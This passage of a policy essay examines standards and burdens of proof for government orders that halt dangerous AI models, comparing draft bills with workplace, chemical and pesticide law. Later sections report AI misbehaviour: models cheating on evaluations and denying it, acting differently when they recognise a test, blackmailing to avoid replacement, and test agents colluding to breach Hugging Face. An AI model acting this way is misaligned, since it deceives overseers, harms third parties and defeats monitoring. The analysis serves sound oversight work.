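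In June, Anthropic had described a way to resolve the dispute. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which set out a range of options for blocking models, suggested that an agency might have to sue for any remedy, but that it could impose a provisional one where a catastrophic risk was imminent, "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold" it. This would give Mowshowitz most of what he wants, because the model would go offline before the case was argued, and a judge would still review the decision, as Cimino wants.

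The framework also set a looser standard for danger than the draft did. One ground for action was a finding, by the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluator, that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards on. The finding would not have to show that the harm was imminent. In exchange, one of the framework's optional safeguards would have stopped the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That is a poor trade if evaluators are weak, because the agency could not act on a danger it had found but the evaluator had missed.

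### Workplaces and chemicals

Cimino's comparison with urgent workplace and chemical dangers is worth checking, because Congress wrote the laws on both to cover emergencies, and both require the agency to go to a judge.

Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor can ask a federal district court to stop work where a danger "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" immediately or before ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. The judge can order everyone out except those needed to correct the danger or to keep a continuous process ready to restart. As Mowshowitz points out, the judge can also issue a temporary order before the employer has heard of the case. The temporary order lasts at most five days.

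Section 13 also lets a worker who might be hurt sue to make the Secretary go to court if the Secretary arbitrarily or capriciously fails to do so. The inspector must tell the workers about the danger immediately, before any judge has ruled. Cimino's account of the draft includes no comparable right for the public.

Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ask a court to seize a chemical, or to order a recall, if the chemical presents "an imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury". The risk counts as imminent if the injury is likely to happen before the EPA could finish an ordinary rule. Since 2016, the Act has required the agency and the court to ignore costs when judging whether the risk is unreasonable. The EPA must sue unless it has already put an emergency rule into immediate effect.

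That emergency power varies with the severity of the measure, and an AI statute could work the same way. The EPA can make a proposed restriction on a chemical effective immediately, on its own authority, if waiting would probably lead to serious or widespread injury. But if the proposed rule would ban the chemical's manufacture or sale outright, the agency must first obtain relief from a court under section 7.

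| Law or draft | Who orders the halt | What the government must show | How the text treats the cost of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 | A federal judge | A danger reasonably expected to kill or seriously hurt someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it | Essential staff may stay so that a continuous process can restart |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 7 | A federal judge | An imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury | Costs play no part in deciding whether the risk is unreasonable |
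| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | A foreseeable and imminent risk to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | The judge must consider harm to the developer, users and the public |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8(f) | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, with the same figures | No mention |

Cimino is right that Congress has trusted judges with urgent dangers. But neither of the older laws singles out the cost of the order for the judge to consider, and both put pressure on the agency to act. The comparison supports Anthropic on who should decide and Calvin on what the judge should weigh. Neither law specifies a standard of proof, so the comparison doesn't support Anthropic or its critics on that question.

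Mowshowitz objects to the comparison with chemicals because a mistake with a frontier model may be permanent. That is a good reason to act quickly at the start, but a weaker reason to let an agency keep a model offline for a year without going to a judge, since the model can't do further harm to the public while it is off. Chemicals are also a closer parallel than he allows, because a persistent poison spreads widely and no one can recall it once it is in a river.

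A halt on AI should include an exception like the one for continuous processes, because an order that stops all internal use of a model also stops the developer from testing a repair. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary allow this testing by exempting particular uses, but it would be safer to exempt supervised testing automatically, unless the danger is that the model might escape during a test.

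### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic at first defended the draft, and a spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino later promised a rewrite of the part on state law, but on blocking he offered only to continue the discussion.

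The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since distanced himself from the text. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported on 1 December that he had again asked the federal government to adopt his proposals for all frontier developers. On 7 December, answering a critic on X, he promised that Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, employee-level access for evaluators, and the power to hold back a model on safety grounds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report that translates the post, says he admitted that the text should not have looked like a complete bill and would have overridden too much state law. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he had not read the text himself and thought his staff had gone beyond their task.

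Neither admission concerns the blocking provisions. Amodei and everyone else in this argument want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model, but they disagree about how much it should have to prove. Anthropic's lobbying is more informative. The political newsletter Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a nearly finished Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting. One of the company's objections, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, was to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". If the company fears that the department could extend an order forever, a standard of proof that rises over time would address much of that fear without weakening the first order.

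### Preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, or both in turn

There are good reasons to require clear and convincing evidence for a long halt. Milder measures are usually available, and in the earlier cost example a full halt was better than a suspension only above 85% probability. Officials have also had time to investigate, so they have less excuse for weak evidence. Finally, a government that dislikes a company can damage it more with a halt than with any other measure here, and the higher standard makes it harder to justify a halt on a pretext.

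The case for a preponderance standard starts with the risk to the public. In *Huddleston* the Court refused to favour the accountants over the people who had invested in a racing track, and the public has more at stake in a dangerous model than those investors had. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so a high standard rewards it for keeping poor records. Some dangers are hard to establish to 75% even when everyone is honest. If testers think it 65% likely that a model is hiding its ability to evade control, few people would want the law to return it to general use.

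On balance, preponderance of the evidence is the better standard for a first final order. It treats the two kinds of mistake as about equally bad, which is a fair assumption for a 90-day halt, and it is higher than anything the FRONTIER Act clearly requires. But it is too low for a halt that officials can renew indefinitely. Each renewal harms users and the developer more than the one before, because customers leave and rivals release better models, until the halt has in effect destroyed the product.

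A statute could therefore require a preponderance for the first 90 days and clear and convincing evidence for each renewal. By the first renewal the model could have been offline for 135 days, counting 45 under the provisional order. Suppose officials obtained the first order when they thought it 70% likely that the model had a dangerous flaw, and that testing since then had an even chance of finding the flaw if it existed. If the testers found nothing, the probability has fallen to

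(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 54%.

After four months of testing that found nothing, officials could still barely justify renewing the order under a constant preponderance standard, but not under the rising standard. If the testers did find the flaw, the government would have little trouble meeting either standard.

The Supreme Court has reasoned in a similar way about detention. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the government was detaining immigrants it had ordered deported but could find no country to take them. The Court presumed that six months' detention was reasonable, and held that the longer someone had been detained, the sooner deportation had to be expected for detention to continue. Halting a company's product is less serious than detaining a person, but in both cases a temporary power needs more justification the longer it lasts.

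A developer might delay the tests until the first 90 days have passed. As with a throttle, days lost to such delays should not count toward the 90, and a judge should be able to assume that the tests the developer blocked would have gone badly. The higher standard of proof should apply only to the facts that create the risk, such as whether the filter fails, and not to the catastrophe itself.

If the evidence meets the preponderance standard but still falls short of the higher one, officials should replace the halt with a restriction, which they could keep on a preponderance. For example, a developer could re-release a model suspected of helping people make pathogens with its biology answers blocked, or only to customers whose identity it had checked. Limits on users do not contain a model that might escape its developer's control, so Congress could let a judge extend the halt of such a model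 on a preponderance, 90 days at a time, if the judge finds that no milder measure would contain it and that the harm would be irreversible.

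## Who must prove the case, and who must prove a restart is safe

When a judge must decide whether to extend a halt, the evidence may be evenly balanced, or the records that would settle the matter may be missing. In either case, the side that bears the burden of persuasion loses.

*Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that who bears the burden of proof can decide a case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a Maryland boy with learning disabilities, thought the school district's plan for his education was inadequate. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district should bear the burden, and the same administrative judge ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were challenging the plan.

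Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, expected very few cases to end with the evidence evenly balanced. That may happen more often in disputes over AI models, because the developer holds most of the evidence, while officials may have only an outside test and an anonymous complaint. The developer can gain by staying silent if officials bear the burden, and officials can gain by not investigating if the developer bears it.

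When the standard of proof is higher than a preponderance, the burden also decides many cases that are not ties.

| Standard | Government must prove danger: the model stops if the probability of danger is | Developer must prove safety: the model stops if the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | above 50% | 50% or more |
| Clear and convincing evidence (about 75%) | 75% or more | above 25% |

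If a legislature kept the "clear and convincing evidence" standard but moved the burden of proof to the developer, it would lower the threshold for a halt from 75% to 25%.

### The government proves danger

At a hearing on a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce bears the burden of proof, but the burden is light because the bill requires only "adequate evidence". Suppose the Secretary's testers gave a model to 20 novices, and six of them completed a dangerous laboratory procedure. The developer ran a similar trial in which nobody did. If the hearing officer couldn't tell which trial was better run, the Secretary would lose under a preponderance standard, but the first trial would probably count as adequate evidence.

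The developer may get more protection from the disclosure rule, which requires the Secretary to give it "all information on which the Secretary relied in issuing the order" before the hearing officer decides. In June Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and under this rule it could have demanded the file. The rule has no exception for classified material, so a Secretary with secret intelligence would have to disclose it or defend the order without it. If Congress adds an exception, it should at least let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence on the developer's behalf.

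### The developer proves safety

US pesticide law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved to suspend most uses of heptachlor and chlordane, two insecticides it suspected of causing cancer. Their sole manufacturer, Velsicol, asked for a hearing. The EPA's rules required the agency to present an affirmative case for suspension, but "the ultimate burden of persuasion" stayed with whoever wanted the product to remain registered.

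The EPA relied on five studies of mice and one of rats. It also showed that over 90% of Americans had residues of the two chemicals in their body fat. Studies of people had not shown whether the chemicals were safe. The administrative judge who heard the witnesses recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling" to find the chemicals conclusively carcinogenic in animals. The head of the EPA overruled him twelve days later.

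The D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Velsicol argued that suspension was so drastic that the agency should have to prove the hazard. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that this would defeat the purpose of an interim measure, which is to protect people while the agency gathers a fuller record. A "substantial likelihood" of serious harm was enough to justify suspension. Once the EPA had shown a risk, Velsicol had to show that the benefits outweighed it.

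The Supreme Court later rejected part of Leventhal's reasoning. The Administrative Procedure Act gives the "burden of proof" to whoever proposes an order, which Leventhal took to mean only the burden of production. In *Director v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), a case about benefits for sick miners, the Court held that it means the burden of persuasion. It struck down a Labor Department rule under which a miner won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The pesticide rule probably survives, because the Act allows other statutes to assign the burden differently, and pesticide law requires a manufacturer to establish that its product is safe enough to register. Congress would have to be equally explicit if it wanted AI developers to bear the burden of persuasion in a formal hearing.

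It would also be a bigger change for AI, because American developers can release a model without first proving anything to a regulator. A pesticide manufacturer has to satisfy the EPA before it sells anything, so at a suspension hearing it faces a question it has already had to answer.

Even where the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, it can gain from delay if its product stays on sale. Formal hearings on cancelling a pesticide's use averaged more than 1,000 days, according to *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure. The heptachlor suspension took under five months, partly because the EPA's rules limited the hearing to 40 days, with 10 more if necessary (EPA's *Train Stops Manufacture of Heptachlor/Chlordane, Cites Imminent Cancer Risk*). A developer that had to prove safety while its model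 stayed online might likewise have little reason to hurry.

For AI, the developer's proof would probably be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapts the idea to AI. Under its framework, a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm, or that AI advisers that have proved credible judge it safe.

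Suppose a developer claims that its model, with a new filter, will not help a novice grow a pathogen. The developer might need to show that the filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests, that the few answers that get through are of little use, and that nobody can reach a version without the filter. If an examiner is 90% sure of each step and the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 73% chance of being sound (0.9³). That meets a preponderance standard but falls just short of clear and convincing evidence.

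A safety case can also be wrong, even if it is long and expensive. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was already safe. An AI developer has the same temptation to assume its system is safe, and more money at stake. A law that requires a safety case should also provide funding for someone outside the company to look for flaws in it.

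### The burden moves

Under a third approach, the government makes a first showing, and the developer must then answer it. For example, officials might show that testers got past a model's filter in 40 of 1,000 attempts. If the developer offers no answer, the government wins. If the developer produces tests of a repaired filter, the result depends on which burden shifted to the developer. If only the burden of production shifted, officials must still persuade the judge that the model is dangerous. If the burden of persuasion shifted too, the developer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

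The FRONTIER Act would shift the burden of persuasion to the private auditors it licenses. An auditor would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it "demonstrates" that it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. This is fair because the auditor can prove all of that from its own reports.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer should have to prove facts that only it can know, such as whether it has shut down every internal copy of a model or which customers received a version without a filter. Otherwise, officials could lose a strong case because they could not see inside the company. The government should keep the burden of persuasion on whether the model is dangerous, since it is asking to stop a product that people use.

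### Missing records

A developer that refuses to hand over its test results should expect officials to assume that the results were bad. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, and US agencies can draw one, as courts can. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Nobody could tell the court what the stones were worth, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

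How much a missing record proves depends on why it might be missing. Suppose officials think it 20% likely that a model helped someone plan an attack, and then learn that the developer has deleted the relevant logs. If a developer with something to hide would delete them 30% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%.

But many companies delete logs on a schedule to protect their users' privacy. If an innocent developer would have deleted them 25% of the time, the probability rises only to 23%. A law that requires developers to keep certain logs makes the inference much stronger, because an innocent developer then has little reason to delete them.

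Neither House bill does enough to preserve evidence. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers and their auditors keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but section 8 does not require a developer under an emergency order to preserve its logs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its automatic operating records), but only after it receives an order, when logs from the week of the incident may already be gone. Neither bill mentions adverse inferences.

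Since 2015, federal judges have been able to tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to keep them from the other side. For careless losses, judges can order only milder remedies. That rule does not bind agency hearings, and Congress could go further for records that a statute required the developer to keep. If such records are missing, the developer should have to prove the fact they would have settled. It should not automatically lose the whole case, because a missing log about one customer is not evidence of whether the filter works.

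The same principle should apply to the government. If officials claim that a secret test proved a model dangerous but will not show it even to a judge, the judge should assume the test proved less than they claim.

### From the first order to the restart

The burden can change sides several times during a single dispute. The two House bills differ most in what happens after the first order.

| Stage | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
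|---|---|---|
| First order | The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination of danger | The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred |
| Challenge inside the department | The Secretary must show adequate evidence at a hearing | The developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the bill assigns no burden |
| Challenge in court | The developer must show that a final order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | The developer has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review, and the bill sets no test |
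| Renewal | The Secretary must make a new finding at least every 90 days | None, because the order has no end date |
| Restart | The developer can apply, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days | No procedure |

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, asking for reconsideration does not pause the order. If the Secretary has not answered after five days, the request counts as refused. A developer that asked at the end of the two-day deadline could therefore be refused within a week of the order without receiving any reasons. Two days is very little time to find out why a complicated system misbehaved.

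The short deadline helps the developer in one way, because the Secretary cannot delay a court case by failing to act on the request. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill does not ban early review, so the developer could probably ask the D.C. Circuit immediately to suspend the order. But a developer that finishes a repair on day 70 has missed the deadline for going to court, and the bill gives it no right to a new decision. The model could stay off for years because the department has not made one.

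The FRONTIER Act deals with restarts much better, because the Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed, and must give written reasons for any refusal. The Secretary can summarily reject a second application unless it depends substantially on facts that are new or were not reasonably available before. A later repair would normally supply such facts.

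The bill does not specify who must prove that a repair works. Under the ordinary rule in *Schaffer*, the developer would have to, since it is asking for the change. At the end of the 90 days, the burden returns to the Secretary, who must make a new finding or let the order lapse. If neither side acts, the model can restart under the FRONTIER Act but stays off under the AI Kill Switch Act.

It makes sense for the developer to bear the burden during the fixed term, because it made the repair and knows most about it. But it should have to prove only that it has repaired the flaw named in the order. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every respect, and a developer that had to do so might never restart. The order should also set measurable criteria. In June the government published no figure for Anthropic's new filter to meet, and an order that required only "adequate safeguards"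 would leave developers guessing in the same way.

Suppose officials halted a model when they thought it 70% likely to have a dangerous flaw, and the developer has since installed a repair. If testers are 90% sure the repair would fix such a flaw, the chance that the danger remains is 7%, and the model should return. If they think the repair has only an even chance of working, the chance that the danger remains is 35%. The developer could then restart the model if it had to prove safety by a preponderance of the evidence, but not if it needed clear and convincing evidence. Throttling was the best choice between 20% and 40% in the earlier cost example, so the model could come back slowly, with a limited number of users, while testing continues.

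### How deference can undo a standard

A court that defers to an agency asks whether the agency's decision was reasonable, and may uphold it without agreeing. Suppose a statute allows a halt only if a preponderance of the evidence shows that the model is dangerous. A judge thinks the model is 35% likely to be dangerous, but accepts that a reasonable official could put the figure anywhere from 20% to 55%. The halt ends if the judge has to decide the matter afresh, but stays in force if the judge must accept any reasonable finding.

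Courts have several names for this kind of review. In the pesticide case, the statute required the D.C. Circuit to uphold an order supported by "substantial evidence", which Leventhal described as "something less than the weight of the evidence". The EPA needed only the support of some respectable scientists, even if others disagreed. Experts on AI disagree at least as much, so an agency could usually find some who shared its view.

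*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still leave some choices to an agency. The ruling did not remove the deference that agencies receive on facts. A judge would therefore decide what a "material" risk means in the FRONTIER Act, but would still defer to the Secretary's finding that a particular model posed such a risk.

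Two rulings on Anthropic show how differently judges can apply deference. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let it use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon acted under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. The government had largely given up its claim that Anthropic could reach its models through a back door once the department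 was using them, and was relying mainly on distrust based on the company's public criticism.

Lin also used a shifting burden. Anthropic first showed that the government appeared to have punished it for its speech. The government then had to rebut that showing but failed to do so.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for it. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

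The statutes explain some of the difference. The statute at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one at issue in Washington refers to "any person" and includes attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. The latter also lets a court uphold a designation based on classified information (FindLaw), which the company might never see. The government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

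But the judges also treated uncertainty differently. Lin wanted a reason to think that Anthropic specifically might commit sabotage, and noted that any AI supplier could try to slip something harmful into an update. The D.C. Circuit treated the department's doubt about how Claude would behave as a reason to exclude it. When officials can win because they are unsure, the company in effect has to prove that it is safe, whoever bears the burden of proof under the statute.

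That may be tolerable when the government is choosing what to buy, since even Lin agreed that the department could pick another supplier. It would be much harder to defend for an order that took a model away from everyone. The appeals ruling also may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

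Both statutes require officials to determine that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin also found only boilerplate on this point, with no sign that anyone had considered an alternative. A judge can check whether officials considered alternatives without knowing anything about AI or second-guessing a forecast. Whichever ruling survives, an AI statute should require officials to record which milder measures they considered and why each would fail.

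Congress can also tell judges not to defer to the agency. Under the Freedom of Information Act, when an agency withholds a document, the court decides the matter afresh and the agency must prove that withholding it is justified. The same two rules would suit a long halt. More lenient review makes sense for the first few weeks, because officials have had to act on incomplete evidence and a judge would have no better evidence.

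### The film censor's burden

Free-speech law gives developers another argument that the government should carry the burden of proof. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a censor must prove that a film is unprotected speech, and must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court must then decide promptly. Under Maryland's system the exhibitor had to sue, and many would have given up because a lawsuit cost more than one film was worth.

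The FRONTIER Act would fail this test if it applied. The developer has to start the lawsuit, and courts ordinarily cannot review a provisional order for up to 45 days. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court applied *Freedman* to obscene pictures seized by customs officers and required the government to go to court within 14 days.

Courts have not settled whether *Freedman* applies to AI models. The nearest precedent concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program subject to export rules. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they lacked the safeguards in *Freedman*. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed the rules, and the full court never decided the question. The panel had also relied on the fact that programmers read source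 code and use it to express ideas. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, so a developer would do better to base a free-speech claim on the model's answers.

Later cases have narrowed *Freedman*. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), about licences for sex shops and adult cinemas, three justices thought the city did not have to go to court or bear the burden of proof there, because it was not judging particular films and a business whose survival depended on a licence had every reason to sue. A large AI developer has at least as much reason to sue, and can afford better lawyers than Freedman could.

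Courts would therefore probably not apply *Freedman* to every halt. But *Freedman* also rested on the concern that a censor, whose job is to censor, may be less ready than a judge to see the value of what he bans. An official whose job is to prevent AI disasters may likewise undervalue the models he suspends. Congress could make the government go to court within 14 days of suspending a model and prove its case there, even if the Constitution does not require it.

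## What tests, logs and incidents can prove, with a worked case

If officials had 14 days to go to court and prove that a model was dangerous, they would bring whatever evidence they had, such as test results, logs, an incident report, an employee's tip or perhaps a secret intelligence report. Any of these can be accurate and still prove very little. A good measure of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models. If it also flags 80% of harmless ones, the ratio is 1 and a flag is worthless as evidence. If it flags 8% of harmless ones, the ratio is 10.

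### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as find and exploit a flaw in software. Success is usually strong evidence that it can, because a model rarely completes a long technical task by luck. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, since the testers may have given the model too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions.

A passing score can also mislead, if the model cheated. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and reviewed the record of every run. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%. The remaining passes, about 15% of all attempts, came from cheating, such as looking up a published solution. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one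 cybersecurity benchmark, though different models and methods may explain part of the gap. Because cheating made some models' scores up to five times too high, a regulator who looked only at pass rates could badly overrate a model's skill.

Cheating on a test can itself be evidence of danger. A model that fails to solve a puzzle but breaks into the machine that holds the answer has shown a worrying skill. Any order based on the break-in should cite that skill rather than the one the test was meant to measure.

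### Tests of how a model behaves

Behavioural tests measure what a model does when it has a choice. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated every variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

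| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats very rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A regulator would want to know which, and what that scenario was. The two Gemini 4 models were released within a week of each other, yet one cheated more than twice as often as the other, so a result for one model is poor evidence about others in the same family. Deleting a colleague's file is also far less serious than a catastrophe, so even a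 rate of 62.8% would be a good reason to inspect a model but not to halt it.

Results like these also depend heavily on the setup. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that closing simple loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and that models which rarely cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, where models can pass only by cheating, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set and far less often in another. Kouremetis lowered the average rate from 33.0% to 8.5% by forbidding cheating in the strictest terms, though four models cheated more after a warning.

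The largest effect appears in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach. In preliminary experiments after the breach, the company found that a model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

In a dispute over a halt, the developer will cite the gentlest test setup and the government the harshest, but the right setup depends on what the order would stop. To withdraw a model from public use, officials should test the version the public uses and try the tricks people use to get around its safeguards. To stop a developer's internal research, they should test the version its researchers use, which may have few safeguards.

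### Models that recognise a test

AI models may behave more carefully when they are being tested, as many people do when they drive with an examiner in the car. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, not far behind the human comparison group's 0.92.

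Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where the model found out that an executive was about to replace it and that it could blackmail him. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it had written that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it had written that this was a test. Recognising the test may not have caused the better behaviour, since the runs may have differed in other ways. Still, a regulator who saw only the runs in which the model had written that this was a test would have badly underestimated the risk of blackmail.

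In the Hugging Face breach, recognising the test seems to have made the agents behave worse. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, and some of them found the published paper about it and inferred that an automated grader would check how they had got each answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents already had the right answers but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of this supposed check. The company's grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

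Officials therefore can't assume that a model is more dangerous in real use than in tests. They can read its written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and compare those runs with the rest. Asking the model afterwards is less useful. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

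### Why a clean test proves little

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If it fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the model could still fail 1% of the time. If users sent it a million similar requests a day, that would be 10,000 daily failures. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs.

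The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Running the same scenario five times mostly shows how the model handles that scenario. If a model passed all five runs of each of 25 scenarios, a cautious tester would set *n* at 25 rather than 125 when estimating its failure rate in new situations, which gives an upper limit of about 12%. The rule does not cover kinds of situations that the testers never tried.

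If models recognise tests, even an unlimited number of clean runs may not rule out danger. Suppose officials think it 20% likely that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would fail 1% of runs. Such a model has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs in a row, while a safe model always passes. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.05, and 300 clean runs reduce the probability of danger from 20% to about 1%. If half of all dangerous models would recognise the test and behave perfectly in it, the ratio is about 0.52. The probability then falls only to about 12%, and no number of further clean runs would bring it below 11%.

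### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how evidence about a dangerous system builds up and who gets to see it. OpenAI was running thousands of agents through ExploitGym with many of its usual safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

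The table shows which standard the evidence would probably have met at each date for the claim that OpenAI's test agents were a danger to outside systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | On what OpenAI's staff knew | On what officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a hidden message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Reasonable suspicion | None |
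| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Reasonable grounds to believe, taken together with May | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by AI agents, which it had reported to law enforcement | Unchanged, because nobody at OpenAI had made the connection | Proof of an attack, but at most a hunch about OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents held credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Clear and convincing evidence | Unchanged, on the public record |
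| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence |

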